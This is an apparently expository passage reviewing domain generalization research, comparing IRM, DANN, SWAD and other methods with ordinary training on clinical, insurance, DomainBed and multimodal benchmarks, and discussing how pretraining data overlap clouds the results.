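Two studies from 2021 created domains by biased sampling and reached different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues used the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients to compare ordinary training with seven other methods, including IRM, at predicting which patients would die in hospital. The researchers dropped patients according to sex and outcome, so that of those who remained in one training region, 80% of the men and 5% of the women had died, compared with 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the test region. They did the same, with weaker associations, for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The table shows the AUROC in the test domain when the researchers chose settings using only the training domains.

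| Task | Model receives patient's sex | Ordinary training | Range of the other seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths | no | 0.766 | 0.750–0.782 |
| Hospital deaths | yes | 0.652 | 0.618–0.657 |
| Pneumonia | no | 0.640 | 0.571–0.653 |
| Pneumonia | yes | 0.669 | 0.558–0.639 |

No method was consistently better than ordinary training, and none made predictions fairer to men and women while also improving accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot overcome spurious correlations created by subsampling.

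The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because none of the seven methods enforces φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, the condition that suits selection on Y and Z. The sampling also changed the death rate, which works out from the published proportions at 32%, 45% and 38% in the three training regions and 17% in the test region. IRM's condition therefore fails for the features that an invariant predictor should use.

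The other study, by Liu, Hu and colleagues, had more success. Their method, heterogeneous risk minimisation, does not need domain labels. It sorts the pooled data into groups in which the unstable features relate differently to the label, then uses these groups as domains to find stable features. It then repeats both steps with the improved groups.

In their simulation, 95% of the training data was selected by one rule and 5% by a rule that favoured the opposite association. With the strongest selection, the worst error across ten test domains was 0.690 for ordinary training, 0.475 for IRM with domain labels and 0.463 for the new method.

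Under this selection rule, inclusion depended on the spurious feature and on f(φ*), the part of the label that the stable features determine, but not on the remaining noise in the label. The expected label given the stable features was therefore the same in every domain, as IRM requires. In the clinical test, however, inclusion depended on the label itself.

Liu, Hu and colleagues also used real data on who buys car insurance. They selected samples so that sex was associated with purchase, then reversed the association in the test data. Both IRM and their own method did better than ordinary training. However, one of the three training domains they gave IRM already had the reversed association, which made the spurious feature easier to detect.

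### Recent comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that ordinary training is hard to beat, and later studies mostly confirm this. Vuong and colleagues report average accuracy on five image data sets from the 2020 paper's benchmark, DomainBed.

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | minimises pooled error | 63.3% |
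| IRM | seeks Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | 61.6% |
| DANN | seeks φ(X) ⊥ E | 62.6% |
| CDANN | seeks φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | 62.0% |
| SWAD | averages the network's weights over the course of training | 66.9% |
| SWAD with IRM | combines the two | 65.4% |

Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where its accuracy was 33.9%, against 40.9% for ordinary training. The ranking of DANN and CDANN conflicts with what Wang and Veitch would expect. They consider most such benchmarks anti-causal, which should favor CDANN, the conditional method, and they cite an earlier comparison in which it did better.

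Vuong and colleagues explain part of the problem with a bound. If a method forces the representation to have the same distribution in two domains, the error rates in those domains must add up to at least the difference between their label distributions. For example, if 20% of labels are positive in one domain and 80% in the other, a classifier that satisfies φ(X) ⊥ E predicts positive equally often in both, so its error rates sum to at least 60 percentage points. Vuong and colleagues instead align representations only among inputs with similar predicted labels, which raised average accuracy to 64.6%, or 67.9% with SWAD.

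*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reviews the evidence and cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of ordinary training, beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. One exception is *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), which reports that its method substantially outperformed the alternatives. That method does not use domain labels, so its success is not evidence for the independence conditions.

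Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, the largest recent comparison of models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ordinary training. The main exception was diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method was right in 78.2% of cases and ordinary training in 69.9%. Networks trained on the target domain reached 99.9%. Another method, MBCD, was the best on kitchen videos with sound but worse than ordinary training at diagnosing motor faults.

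One of their nine methods, JAT, directly discourages the representation from revealing the domain. When training used several domains, JAT's average accuracy exceeded that of ordinary training by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points across all four data collections and every combination of inputs. This is modest but consistent evidence that removing domain information can help, but it does not show that the resulting predictors are counterfactually invariant.

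Large pretrained models make such benchmarks harder to interpret, because their training data may have included the supposedly new domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on the standard data sets without further training. It suggests this overlap as a possible reason.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested the idea by training CLIP only on natural photographs. This model did much worse on drawings and other renditions than one trained on the same number of ordinary web images. Varied pretraining data can thus have the same effect as adding domain B in the coin example, where a model trained the ordinary way stopped relying on Z once the pool contained enough cases that contradicted it. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) therefore splits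 the DomainBed images by how well pretraining covers them, so that researchers can compare methods on the poorly covered ones.

These benchmarks also provide little evidence of how well a method handles selection on Y and Z. In several, the domains are photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the test style is absent from training. Selection on Y and Z changes only how often familiar combinations of the two occur. A method that fails to recognise a sketched giraffe after training on photographs might still work on a new mix of cows on pasture and cows on beaches.
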